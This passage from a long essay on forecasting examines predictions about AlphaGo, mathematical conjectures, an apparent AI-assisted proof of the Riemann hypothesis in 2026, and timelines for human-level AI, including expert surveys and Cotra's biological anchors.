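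AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published the day before the match, Brundage (2016) collected several earlier forecasts and objected that the pessimistic ones had never been a consensus, since nobody had surveyed the experts properly.

| Forecaster | Made in | Time until a program beats the best players | Implied date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
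| Piet Hut | 1997 | A hundred years or more | 2097 or later | Deccan Herald |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu | 2007 | Within ten years | By 2017 | IEEE Spectrum |
| Hiroshi Yamashita | 2011 | Four years | 2015 | Brundage |
| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | About ten years | 2024 | Brundage |
| Michael Bowling | 2015 | Five years at most | By 2020 | Brundage |

Yamashita got within a year of the right answer by extrapolating from the programs' past ratings. Bowling had built a program that essentially solved one form of poker. He gave his estimate after programmers had begun trying neural networks on Go, which may have helped him.

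### Was it a jump?

AlphaGo looks like a jump on a chart of the best Go programs by year, and Diamond called it a "large, sudden jump in strength". AlphaGo had won 99.8% of its games against other programs, which by the Elo formula implies a lead of over 1,000 points. Chess programs took about twenty years to gain that much. The exact figure is unreliable when one side wins nearly every game, but the gap was clearly large. According to Brundage, AlphaGo's networks played better without tree search than existing programs did with it.

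Brundage nevertheless thought much of the jump came from computing power and effort. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips, while Brundage could find hardly any rival with more than about 36 processors. The smallest version had 48 processors and one graphics chip, and it was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs. Changing the hardware alone moved AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. DeepMind also had a team of 15 to 20 people, compared with one or two at Facebook, whose program was improving quickly with neural networks. Charts that ignore these differences make the jump look larger. The chart at computer-go.info, for example, includes both a 2014 event played on two-core laptops and the match against Fan Hui, in which AlphaGo used more than a thousand processors.

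*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a dispute over whether AI advances gradually or suddenly, in which AlphaGo is a contested example. Paul Christiano, who expects gradual progress, has argued that AlphaGo's rapid gains were possible because so few people had invested in Go before.

Both readings seem partly right. At equal computing power, the jump would have been much smaller. But a company that bought a thousand processors for a Go program in 2003 would have gained very little, because nobody yet had a method that could use them. A forecaster outside Google also could not have known that it would spend so much on a board game, just as the fusion planners of 1976 could not foresee their budgets.

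Once the networks existed, a usable trend appeared almost immediately. Before the match with Lee, Brundage plotted AlphaGo's rating against the number of graphics chips, extended the line to allow for longer thinking time, and got about 3500, roughly Lee's rating. Since DeepMind was also improving the program, Brundage gave it a very good chance of winning. Lee had seen only the games against Fan Hui and was confident that he would win.

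AlphaGo kept improving after that. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world. By October DeepMind had a version that learned entirely by playing itself, and it won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke (Grace 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*). That corresponds to a gain of about 360 rating points in five months, which would take seven years at the pace of computer chess.

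### How far to trust the ratings

Chess is the better case for extrapolation, but Go had a trend too. In 2013, before AlphaGo, Grace found that Go programs had improved by about one handicap stone a year for three decades. On computer-go.info's scale, Handtalk was at about amateur 6-kyu in 1997, and Crazy Stone's win in 2013 put it at about 5½-dan, between ten and eleven stones stronger. The best professionals were another three and a half stones ahead. At the pace of those fifteen years, programs would have caught up in 2018, two years later than they did. At Grace's pace, they would have caught up in late 2016 or early 2017.

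These are crude estimates from a few games, and Ishida was well past his best in 2013. They are still far more accurate than Hut's estimate of a hundred years, and more accurate than Coulom's estimate of ten.

Chess programmers could explain why their trend should continue, because they knew that six times the computing power would let a program search another ply and roughly how much a ply improved its play. In Go, the gains came from a series of separate ideas. When an idea began to yield smaller gains, as random games seemed to in 2014, the most recent ratings suggested a long wait, and a forecaster had to guess whether somebody would find another idea. Yamashita's forecast came close because somebody found one. Brundage doubts that allowing for the slowdown would have led a forecaster to predict ten years or more, so part of Coulom's error may have come from his own sense of how hard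 the problem was.

### Good's signpost

Extrapolation can give the right date for a milestone without showing what will follow. In 1976 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace of" machine ultra-intelligence, meaning a machine far cleverer than any person. Programs reached that strength by the end of the 1980s and went on to beat the world champion, but they could only play chess. Good had assumed that a machine would need something like general intelligence to play so well, but Deep Blue did it by examining 200 million positions a second with an amateur's judgement.

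Muehlhauser asks how obvious this mistake would have been in 1976. It probably would not have been very obvious, since most chess programmers were then still trying to imitate human thinking. The *New York Times* made a similar assumption about Go in 1997, when it reported that a win over a human champion would be a sign that AI was becoming "as good as the real thing". The article's writer no longer thought so after AlphaGo's victory. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out to him that AlphaGo could not have played even a similar game with different rules. But he was right in 1997 that a Go program would need to recognise subtle patterns. The neural networks that gave AlphaGo this ability have since proved useful for far more than games.

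## Mathematical conjectures, from Hilbert's guesses to the Riemann hypothesis

Conjectures are statements that mathematicians believe but cannot yet prove. Proving one requires no light engine, pure graphite or superconducting magnet, so it depends more completely on finding the key idea than building aeroplanes or reactors did. A conjecture's wording can stay the same for centuries, and it is usually easy to say what year it was proved. Henri Farman's aeroplane flew in a circle in 1908 although it could hardly lift any fuel. Proofs have no such crude early versions, because an argument with a missing step does not prove the conjecture.

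### Hilbert's ranking

In a lecture on number theory in Göttingen in about 1920, David Hilbert, who had posed his 23 problems two decades earlier, ranked three famous problems by how soon he expected each to be solved. Carl Ludwig Siegel, then a student, was in the audience. Constance Reid tells the story in her biography of Hilbert, and Cosgrave (2005) quotes her account in *Hilbert's seventh problem. Gelfond, Schneider*.

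Hilbert told an audience that he was very hopeful he would live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers. He said that Fermat's last theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, seemed to need entirely new methods, but that the youngest people in the room might live to see it solved. He said nobody present would live to see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning that it is not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

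The proofs came in the reverse of the order Hilbert had predicted. Alexander Gelfond showed in 1929 that a closely related number, 2^√−2, is transcendental. Siegel soon extended the method to 2^√2 but refused to publish, because he was sure that Gelfond would do the same, and Rodion Kuzmin published a proof in 1930. Andrew Wiles completed the proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1994. The Riemann hypothesis remained open until 2026. Hilbert died in 1943, having seen only the proof he had said he would not live to see. He was nearly right about Fermat, though, since a nineteen-year-old in that lecture hall would have been about 93 when Wiles finished.

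Some writers on forecasting know the story from Erdős and Graham's *Old and new problems and results in combinatorial number theory* (1979), which introduces it with the words "said something like this". In their version Hilbert says that probably everyone present will see the Riemann hypothesis proved, which is bolder than hoping to see it himself. Reid's version is better evidence because, according to her, Siegel reminded Hilbert of the remark in a letter about ten years after the lecture, when both men could still remember it. MIRI, which quotes Erdős and Graham, gives the number in the third problem as (√2)^√2. That is the square root of 2^√2, and a number is transcendental exactly when its square root is, so the slip doesn't affect the mathematics.

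Hilbert told his audience that there had recently been much progress on the Riemann hypothesis, and he based his order on extrapolating from it. G. H. Hardy had proved in 1914 that infinitely many of the points the hypothesis concerns are where Riemann said they should be, and Harald Bohr and Edmund Landau had shown that nearly all the rest are very close. Hilbert's confidence may have varied, since he is also supposed to have said that if he woke after sleeping for a thousand years, he would first ask whether anyone had proved the hypothesis.

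Hilbert had no progress on 2^√2 to judge from, and he had written in 1900 that such problems "must lead us to entirely new methods". Gelfond's method was not entirely new. To show that e^π is transcendental, he supposed that it was not. The function e^(πz) would then have an algebraic (non-transcendental) value at every point a + bi with a and b whole numbers. Gelfond expanded the function as a series built on those points. He showed that the later coefficients had to be extremely small, but that no coefficient could be that small unless it was zero. The series would therefore stop, and e^(πz) would be a polynomial, which it is not. George Pólya had used the same sort of series in 1916, for functions whose values are whole numbers. So part of the method was already in print when Hilbert said that nobody in the room would live to see the problem solved.

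Erdős and Graham tell the story to excuse themselves in advance, in case some of the problems on their own list turn out to be easy. But one bad ranking does not show that mathematicians can never judge how close a proof is. Computational Complexity's *Problem X won't be solved in MY lifetime* (2022) reports a prediction that was right. After a 1989 episode of *Star Trek* in which Fermat's last theorem is still open in the far future, Larry Washington, a number theorist at the University of Maryland, was asked when someone would solve it, and he said within ten years. He had better evidence than Hilbert, because in 1986 Kenneth Ribet had shown that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about certain curves, which gave mathematicians a definite route to a proof.

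The blogger also asked about the Riemann hypothesis. Washington, who was about ten years older, answered, "In your lifetime but not in mine." Both were in good health in March 2022, four and a half years before the proof.

### How long conjectures wait

In December 2010, Arbesman and Courtland tried in *New Scientist* to replace such guesses with statistics. They looked at how long 18 problems had taken to solve and estimated a 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. That problem asks whether a computer that can quickly check an answer to a puzzle can always find one quickly too. Readers objected that a sample of only solved problems leaves out the ones that have gone unsolved the longest.

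Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, tried again with Wikipedia's list of about 160 conjectures, 144 of which they could date. By January 2012, mathematicians had proved or disproved 60 of these, and 84 were still open. Hisano and Sornette compared how long the 60 had taken to settle with how long the 84 had been open. When they left out waits of less than twenty years, the two sets had nearly the same distribution, apart from a few very old problems. They concluded that they could not reject the simplest model, in which every open conjecture has the same chance of being settled each year. They put that chance at about 1%, which gives an average wait of 100 years.

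Hisano and Sornette had little faith in the result. The number of new conjectures had been tripling every 55 years, roughly in line with world population, so most conjectures on any list are fairly young. A young conjecture can be on the solved list only if someone solved it quickly, which makes conjectures seem to be solved faster than they really are. Hisano and Sornette thought this bias largely hid the true distribution. Missing data have the opposite effect, because a conjecture solved within a few years seldom becomes famous enough for anyone to list it. Three other distributions also fitted about as well as the constant 1%. They said they had too little data, from a profession that was changing too much, for "a meaningful conclusion".

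They nevertheless gave a best guess of 41% that P versus NP would be settled by 2024. They said they had allowed for the growing number of mathematicians, but a constant 1% chance a year gives the same 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. If that is where the figure comes from, it is much too high, because it counts 41 years that had already passed without a solution. Over the remaining twelve years, a 1% chance a year gives about 11%, or about 13% if the chance grows with the number of mathematicians.

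P versus NP is still open. The lack of a solution by 2024 slightly favors a forecaster who gave an 11% chance of one by then over a forecaster who gave 41%, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 (89% divided by 59%).

Under the model, the long wait for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis is not unusual. If each conjecture had a 1% chance of being settled each year, nearly one in five would still be open after 167 years, the time from 1859 to 2026. A forecaster who used only that rate would have given the hypothesis a 1% chance of being settled in 2026, the same as in 1926.

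### What Riemann conjectured

Prime numbers get rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number x, about one whole number in every ln(x) is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If each whole number x from 2 to a million had a chance of 1/ln(x) of being prime, independently of the others, the expected number of primes would be about 78,627. The true number is 78,498, which is 129 fewer.

According to the Riemann hypothesis, this error always stays small. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains it roughly this way: for primes up to n, the error is never much more than the square root of n, which is about what chance alone would produce. For primes up to a million, the square root is 1,000. Mathematicians had known since 1896 that the estimate gets proportionally better as n grows, but that result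 still allowed far larger errors.

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in a different form, about a function called zeta. The primes depend on the points where zeta is zero. A zero's "real part" is how far left or right it lies on a plane, and a zero further to the right allows a larger error in the count of primes. According to Derbyshire's *Prime Obsession* (2003), mathematicians knew by 1900 that all the zeros that matter lie in a strip between 0 and 1 and are symmetrical about the middle, so if there is one at 0.57, there is another at 0.43. Riemann conjectured that they all lie exactly on the middle line, at ½. He wrote in 1859 that he had put the search for a proof aside after "some fleeting vain attempts".

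### The autumn of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced hundreds of mathematical results that its AI had found. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) counts 377 results, and the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, counts 722 manuscripts. One of the results is a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of Riemann's statement. It shows that no zero in the strip is more than 3/8 from the middle line, so none is closer than 1/8 to either edge. Until then nobody had been able to rule out zeros arbitrarily close to the edges.

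This limits the error much less tightly than the full hypothesis would. For primes up to ten quadrillion (10¹⁶), the full hypothesis allows an error of around 10⁸, and the October result allows one of around 10¹⁴. But the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that the vast majority of the full hypothesis's consequences follow from the October result. Mathematicians had long expected that any such proof would have to introduce new concepts, but this one introduced none. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it partly relied on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

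Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on number theory with the company's AI, Claude, for months. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes Alpöge's timeline, which starts with an argument OpenAI released on 6 October and ends with a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis on 16 November. The generalized hypothesis extends the original to a whole family of functions like zeta. Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November.

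He published it only as code, about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The same day, Andrew Sutherland reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the code proves the right statement and that the proof is correct.

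The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for a related problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To limit how many solutions an equation could have, Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, so the equation has at most 1,000 solutions. But if the polynomial has a tenfold zero at each solution, as (x − 3)¹⁰ has at 3, the equation has at most 100. Mathematicians find repeated zeros by differentiating, which was the obstacle to applying the method to ordinary primes, because nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

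The new idea was to imitate the repeated zeros with theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another on a different space. Each lift in a long chain imitates one repetition. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts to deal with the primes up to X, or a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge had seen how to combine two ideas in a simpler setting and had found the corresponding setting for the real problem. He wrote in the letter that Mowshowitz quotes that, after that, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

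The chain of lifts fits the description of a key, though most of the argument around it is older. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whose comments Torres summarizes, thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. In 2025 a number theorist could have said truthfully that nobody knew how to prove the hypothesis, even though a large part of the proof had already been published.

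Some people concluded afterwards that the problem was easier than everyone had thought. Häggström calls replies of this kind mostly "cope". The October proof gives these replies some support, because it needed no new concepts. But a proof of 17 million lines is hard to call easy, at least for people. Alpöge expects others to simplify it enormously. If they get it down to a few hundred pages, it will be more plausible that human mathematicians could have found it by themselves.

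### The forecasts

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' forecasts of events. In November 2025, its page for isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) showed a 38% chance. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions, including the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP, and in 2000 a foundation offered a million dollars for solving each one. On a related question listed on that page, 21 forecasters predicted that the Riemann hypothesis would be solved in December 2059 and P versus NP in September 2072.

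| Forecast made | Forecaster | Expected date of a proof | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1920 | David Hilbert | Within his own lifetime, he hoped | Cosgrave |
| By March 2022 | Larry Washington | After his death, within the lifetime of someone ten years younger | Computational Complexity |
| November 2025 | 21 people on Metaculus | December 2059 | isinlor |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | 2040s | Mowshowitz |
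| About October 2026 | Terence Tao | 2050 | Häggström |
| Mid-November 2026 | Metaculus | About 2035 | Häggström |

The November 2025 figure comes from a different question with few forecasters, so the drop from 2059 to the 2040s may not mean much. Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, follows AI closely and seems to have suggested 2050 after the quasi-Riemann result, though Häggström gives only a rough date for the remark.

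The last forecast was wrong by less than it appears. A central estimate of 2035 means that the forecasters thought a proof about as likely before that year as after it. If they spread the chance evenly, it comes to about 7% a year, so they had not ruled out 2026. Mowshowitz says that many people on Metaculus don't keep their forecasts up to date, and thinks they really expected a proof somewhat before 2035, though still well after 2026.

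Claude did worse when someone asked it for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, apparently when the proof already existed. It answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Hisano and Sornette's 1% a year gives 0.11% for 40 days, and the Metaculus estimate, spread evenly over time, gives about 0.8%. Claude's answer was therefore about half the historical rate, and the Metaculus figure was above the limit it considered reasonable. When told of its mistake, Claude concluded that its biggest error was not considering why someone would ask the question.

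Almost nobody outside Anthropic could have known that the proof was finished on 16 November, four days before the announcement. Number theorists also had a second, unpublished attempt, a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. At least one expert had been reading it for months. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted it on 20 November, a year earlier than planned. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. The draft is therefore no evidence that human mathematicians were about to succeed, but it does show that the public forecasters lacked relevant information.

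A few people were closer. A commenter on Aaronson's blog, who signs as Fan of the Blog, had bet there, apparently for a penny, that somebody would settle the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2027, and claims to have predicted it confidently many times. With so many people making forecasts, one anonymous success proves about as little as H. G. Wells's lucky date for artificial radioactivity. In 2024 an OpenAI employee had suggested, without giving a date, that the company hoped AI would one day prove the hypothesis. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, accused the employee of misleading the public.

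Aaronson's answer has held up best. At a dinner on 19 November, someone asked him how much longer an AI would need to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and suggested several more years. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more, since AI had already got within 3/8 of the critical line. He woke to the news the next morning.

### Easier results must fall first

People who expected a long wait had a better argument than "nobody knows how", because several statements weaker than the Riemann hypothesis were still unproved. Nobody could exclude zeros arbitrarily close to the edge of the strip, or show that the share of zeros off the middle line was negligible. They thought mathematicians would surely prove some of these first, so the full hypothesis must be far away as long as none had been proved.

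The first half of this was correct, since the statement about the edge of the strip was proved first, on 6 October. But the full proof was finished 41 days later and made public after 45 days.

How strongly the lack of a quasi-Riemann theorem suggested that a full proof was far off depends on that interval. On 320 of the 365 days before 20 November 2026, or 88%, an observer would have seen no such theorem, even though the full proof was less than a year away. If the proof had been decades away, the same would have been true on nearly every day. The likelihood ratio is about 1.14, so someone who started at even odds should raise their probability that the proof was far off to 53%.

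There was more warning before Hilbert's other two problems were solved. Gelfond's theorem about 2^√−2 came roughly a year before Kuzmin's proof, and Ribet's link between Fermat's last theorem and the conjecture about curves came eight years before Wiles completed his. In 1980 a mathematician could reasonably have argued that Fermat's last theorem would remain unproved for the next few years because no such route existed. Arguing from a missing intermediate result works well when there is a long gap between that result and the proof. The gap in 2026 was short at least partly because an AI was doing much of the work, and a forecaster used to human mathematicians would have expected it to last years.

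The quasi-Riemann theorem, which everyone watched, may not have been the result that mattered. Alpöge seems to have started from another argument in OpenAI's release, with a weaker conclusion. He seems to have chosen it because he recognized in it a form of Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros, which most outsiders would not have noticed.

Forecasters' behaviour after 6 October is harder to excuse. Anyone who had thought the hypothesis was far from being settled because the easier results were still unproved should have changed their mind considerably when one of them was proved. In mid-November, the central estimate on Metaculus was still nine years away. A method that gets within 3/8 of the line need not get any closer, which is a reason to be unsure of the date but not to favour 2035 over 2027.

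### A trend in the solvers

The pace of progress on the Riemann hypothesis would have led a forecaster to expect a proof too early at some times and too late at others. In 1920 progress looked fast, and Hilbert became too hopeful. In 2022, four years before the proof, Computational Complexity remarked that progress seemed to have died down.

AI had been getting better at mathematics. By early October 2026, OpenAI had announced a result on another Millennium problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, as well as hundreds of other results. According to Torres, most of the October results came from a single prompt each. Forecasters responded by moving the Metaculus date from the 2040s to about 2035 between July and November. But if they had already allowed for AI to keep getting better, new results should have pushed the date later about as often as earlier. Such a large shift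 in a predictable direction suggests that they were reacting to AI's progress instead of anticipating it. However, two readings are not many, and an unlucky run of surprises could have produced the same shift.

However, they had no trend to extrapolate. Chess programmers could compare their programs' ratings with the world champion's, but nobody had a scale that covered both the problems AI had solved and the Riemann hypothesis. Even the count of October's results is either 377 or 722, depending on what one counts, and no number of solved problems implies that a particular one is next. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky concedes that until November one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

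On balance, forecasters seem to have underused the evidence they had. By mid-October, they could easily have defended a chance of perhaps one in four or one in three that a proof would come within two years, but few people publicly gave a similar estimate. Nothing in the evidence pointed to November in particular. What the proof implies about when human-level AI will arrive is a separate question, though people drew some alarming conclusions about it within hours.

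### The price of P versus NP

Traders reacted much more strongly than Metaculus had. Patrick McKenzie, a finance writer quoted by Mowshowitz, says that within five days of the announcement, traders on real-money markets put the chance that somebody would settle P versus NP before 2028 at more than 50%, up from 5% the week before.

Nothing had happened to P versus NP in between. In 2022 *Computational Complexity* reported no progress on it, but some on the Riemann hypothesis. A rise from 5% to 50% moves the odds from 1:19 to 1:1, so the traders treated the Riemann proof as nineteen times as probable in a world where P versus NP was about to be solved as in one where it was not. That ratio seems too high for a single event in a different branch of mathematics, particularly after the October results had already shown what AI could do. It seems more likely that the 5% had been too low.

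Mowshowitz thinks the price should have been above 5% before the jump and that the jump was an overreaction. He had not known that the market existed, so perhaps few people were trading in it. The prices were also hard to reconcile. Traders put the chance of a verified solution by the end of 2026, then 37 days away, at 16%. If that rate continued, the chance of one before 2028 would be about 85%, but traders put it at a little over 50%.

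One explanation is that some buyers suspected that a laboratory already had a proof. The suspicion was not absurd, because Anthropic had been in that position with the Riemann hypothesis a few days earlier. McKenzie did not buy, partly because he doubted that he heard better rumours than others in the market.

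## Human-level AI

Most writers who argue that a solution can be close even when nobody knows how to reach it are mainly concerned with AI, and cite aeroplanes and atomic energy as precedents. Early forecasters of human-level AI mostly expected it too soon, while forecasters in the 2020s have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve.

### The first predictions

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten men spend two months at Dartmouth College the following summer studying what they called artificial intelligence. They conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. They hoped to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and thought a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems in a summer. This was far too optimistic, though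 much more modest than the promise to build a thinking machine by September that people often remember.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) points out that readers at the time had good reason to believe the Dartmouth group's prediction. The organisers included the designer of one of IBM's first computers and the founder of information theory. They had divided the problem into sensible parts and were used to solving hard problems by building simple models first. Computers could already do mathematics that few people could manage, and nobody had yet discovered that understanding an English sentence would be much harder for them. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, predicted that the field's optimism would fade, and he was right. The paper concludes that, by every reasonable measure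 of expertise, people should have trusted the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus.

Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky expected the problem of artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. If a generation is thirty years, that period ended in 1997, when Deep Blue, a computer that could only play chess, beat Garry Kasparov.

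Other experts were more cautious. In a survey published in 1973, Donald Michie asked computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. According to MIRI, the most common answer was more than fifty years, which meant after 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that it "sort of qualifies as an AGI", or artificial general intelligence. The experts who gave that answer were right unless AGI is defined loosely enough to include GPT-4, in which case they were barely right, if at all.

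Muehlhauser discussed the survey in 2013 and was not very impressed, because the answer "more than fifty years" covers both sixty years and six thousand. But the answer still counts against the claim that not knowing how to solve a problem is no evidence that the solution is far off. In 1973 nobody knew how to build human-level AI, and many of the people who understood the problem best correctly expected a long wait.

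People who predicted a date for human-level AI seem to have had little evidence for it. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 such predictions made from 1950 to 2012. More than a third placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, much as fusion researchers have done with power plants. Among predicted dates up to 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, so experts disagreed about as much as non-experts did. They also distinguish goals that people can reach by "grind" from goals that need insight, such as solving the Riemann hypothesis. This is close to the distinction between trends and keys.

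### Surveys and surprises

In 2009 Yudkowsky asked Scott Aaronson whether it was obvious that, in one to ten decades, people would build an AI that could improve itself until it was far beyond them. Aaronson saw no reason in principle why this couldn't happen, but thought "a few thousand years" was a more reasonable estimate. In November 2026 he told a dinner companion that nobody should be sure of such things any more. Very few people who follow AI would defend his 2009 estimate now, though it hasn't been proved wrong, since no such AI exists, and it was about AI well beyond human level.

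The best-known survey is *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), for which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues collected answers from 352 machine-learning researchers. They asked most of the researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance within 45 years. They asked the rest when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and those answers gave a 50% chance within 122 years. The second date was 77 years later than the first, although it should not have been later at all, because occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task can do every occupation.

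Other differences were almost as large. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to be able to do all tasks in 30 years, while those who took it in North America expected this in 74. Neither seniority nor the number of citations made a clear difference. The researchers also thought their own job would be among the last to be automated. Depending on region, they expected machines to take over surgery in 31 to 46 years but AI research in 80 to 124.

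*Thousands of AI Authors* compares the results with those of two later surveys.

| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do all tasks | 50% chance that machines can do all occupations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* |

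For six years the date for all tasks hardly moved. When Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked some of the 2016 respondents again in 2019, their combined date went from 2062 to 2076, though the group was small enough for this to be chance. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for all tasks came forward by thirteen years and the date for all occupations by forty-eight. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two surveys. Forecasters on Metaculus changed their estimates sooner. In 2021 they expected the first truly general AI in 2049, but their date had come forward to 2037 by 2022 and to 2033 by 2023, according to the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*.

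Forecasts of specific achievements are easier to score. The supplement also reports that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI won one in July 2025. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers answered a question about when AI would solve an open mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems. According to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), their median answer was about 2054, which was about 28 years too late. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter at only 30%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites these answers as an example of how far experts disagree,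 and notes that nobody can have a track record at predicting general AI.

Todd scored a range of forecasts against eighteen months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen. Todd's own forecasts were also mostly too slow, including a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. Most forecasters were right, though, to expect little effect on employment or economic output by now.

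These misses should not count as separate pieces of evidence, because most of them come from one mistake. AI began to improve faster in about 2024, and forecasters who doubted that this would last underestimated both AI revenue and AI's progress in mathematics and programming.

### Biological anchors

Computer chess had a quantity that rose steadily and a known level for it to reach. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to find the same for AI. Her quantity was effective compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train a model, multiplied by a factor for how efficiently the methods of the time use it. The level was the amount needed for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

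Nobody knew that amount, so Cotra took several guesses from biology and averaged them, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the main method was to estimate how much calculation a human brain does, then work out how much calculation it would take to train a neural network that does as much. Another guess was the total calculation done by all animal brains during evolution. The average pointed to the 2050s.

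That now looks too late to most people in the field, though it is still defensible under Cotra's demanding definition, which requires the world economy to grow about ten times as fast as it does now. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander traces most of the error to one number. Cotra predicted the growth in spending and the fall in the price of computing quite well, but she expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. Her main source was a study of six image-recognition models, whose results imply about 68% a year. She adjusted that downwards, and acknowledged that she had spent less time on this part of her forecast than on any other.

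Together with some smaller errors, this meant that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster. When John Crox put the observed rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Alexander finds this encouraging, since correcting one or two numbers would have produced an excellent forecast. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, argues that the method was unsound. If an estimate is the product of five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the result will typically be wrong by less than a factor of five. But this works only if every guess is relevant to the answer. How much calculation goes on in worms has no bearing on how much a company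 needs to build an intelligent machine, so averaging it with better guesses doesn't help.

That seems right, but according to Alexander, dropping the bad guesses and keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the date. When a quantity grows more than tenfold a year, even a 1,000-fold error in the required level moves the date by at most three years. This is the best argument for extrapolating effective compute, but it assumes that the growth continues and that some amount of effective compute is enough for human-level AI.

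The second assumption is harder to defend. Yudkowsky (2021) attacks Cotra's method at length in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. In the discussion under it, Carl Shulman argued that computing power deserved the most attention because it had grown far more than the number of researchers. Vanessa Kosoy replied by asking whether alpha-beta pruning, which older chess programs used, could match AlphaGo with any reasonable amount of extra computing power.

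Paul Christiano's figures for chess suggest that the relative importance of hardware and software depends on the level of play. Modern software could have matched the world computer champion of 1995 with about one-fiftieth of the computing. Modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold, so hardware mattered more at that level. Software mattered far more for reaching the level of 2015, because the old programs could hardly play that well however much computing they had. Whether more computing will be enough for human-level AI depends on which of these cases it resembles.

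### Task length and the speed-up at Anthropic

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and uses those times to measure how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate. Most forecasters thought that by the end of 2026 the best models would complete tasks that take people three hours 80% of the time. According to Todd, models reached that level in April.

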